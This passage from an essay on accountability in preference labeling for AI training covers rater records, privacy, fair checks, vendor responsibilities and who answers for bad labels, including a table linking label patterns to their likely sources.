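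The records would also show where one person has unusual power. By counting labels before training, a developer could have learned that one rater had supplied most of those on drug combinations, and then checked that rater's work or asked more people to label the same pairs. Records can't show that those labels changed the model, but the developer can use them to choose which labels to leave out of a retraining experiment.

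Existing proposals partly address rater accountability. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a standard form that records whether experts, other people or models labeled a dataset, and whether they had instructions, scoring criteria and examples. The form helps people decide whether to trust the dataset, but it can't be used to tell one rater from another.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a system whose individual labels can be audited. The system assigns attributes to each answer, such as whether it refuses a harmless request, and then applies fixed rules to decide which answer should win. Because the system records these steps, an auditor who disagrees with a label can find out whether the cause was a wrong attribute, a bad rule or the order in which the system ranks its verdicts. The record doesn't show which of these should change,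 and nobody has yet tested whether it helps human auditors find more errors. Human raters' choices don't come with such a record, but their written reasons can serve a similar purpose.

Detailed records conflict with raters' privacy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* sought to make its data impossible to trace to any individual, understandably, since people had given their personal opinions. As a compromise, the company that employs the raters can keep their names and give the developer only coded IDs. The developer can then run every check described here and ask the employer to follow up. However, codes don't guarantee anonymity, because Chen and colleagues found that a rater's annotations can be distinctive enough to identify the person.

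### Who should answer for a bad label?

Checks also place a burden on people who have little control over their work. A rater can lose a bonus for failing a hidden test because an instruction was vague, and may never learn which label was at fault. In a fair system, the people running the checks would at least pay for the repeated items, tell raters that checks take place, and let them see and dispute a failed one. They would also look for faults in the task before blaming the rater.

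*PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a similar system. Senior reviewers spot-check every batch of labels. When raters skip unusually many items, the reviewers examine the difficulty of the items and the raters' workload. The project also aims to document who is responsible for what and where problems should be escalated.

Often the instructions are at fault. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many projects don't tell raters how to judge an answer, especially when the raters are experts, and leave the reward model to infer the criteria from their choices. Even experts then take shortcuts, such as judging citations without reading carefully. A developer who never told raters to open the sources can't reasonably blame them for not doing so.

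Working conditions can also affect label quality. A company could test for the effects of stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose by giving the same rater similar pairs early and late in a shift. If the labels get worse only late in the shift, the company should shorten the shift before considering replacing the rater.

Many developers hire raters through a vendor, which may control their pay and conditions. In the Community Alignment project, the vendor set hourly rates of $28 to $90 according to the rater's education and country, while the researchers told raters to follow their own opinions. When each party controls different things, comparing groups of raters can suggest which party a problem began with.

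| Pattern in the labels | Likely source | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| One rater differs from others on the same pairs under the same instructions | Carelessness, a misunderstanding or a minority view | The rater, after a chance to explain |
| Labels get worse late in long shifts | Workload | Whoever sets the hours, often the vendor |
| Raters from one vendor differ from everyone else on the same pairs | Recruitment, training or pay | The vendor |
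| Errors rise everywhere after an update to the instructions | The instructions | The developer |
| The labels follow the instructions but the model behaves badly | The choice of data, training or testing | The developer |

These patterns are only clues. A vendor's raters may differ because they live in another country and have different values, and the developer may have hired them for that reason.

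It is reasonable to hold raters responsible for what they agreed to do and could control, which usually means reading the answers, choosing honestly and reporting instructions they don't understand. That justifies withholding a bonus from someone who clicks at random, whether or not the clicks affected the model. A vendor should be held responsible for hiring people without the necessary knowledge, setting quotas that leave no time to read, and hiding problems it knows about.

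The developer has the largest share of the responsibility, because it writes the instructions, decides how to combine the labels, tests the model and chooses to release it. It can't inspect millions of labels, but it can inspect a sample and test the model on the subjects where mistakes would do the most harm, so it doesn't have to simply trust its suppliers. Its share is still the largest when raters serve as evidence or authority in Coyne's sense, because it decides whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

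Sabotage is the clearest exception, because a rater who intentionally chooses dangerous answers has done wrong whatever the instructions said. But if one person's labels were enough to make a released model dangerous, the developer also has to explain why nobody else labeled those pairs and why its tests didn't detect the danger.
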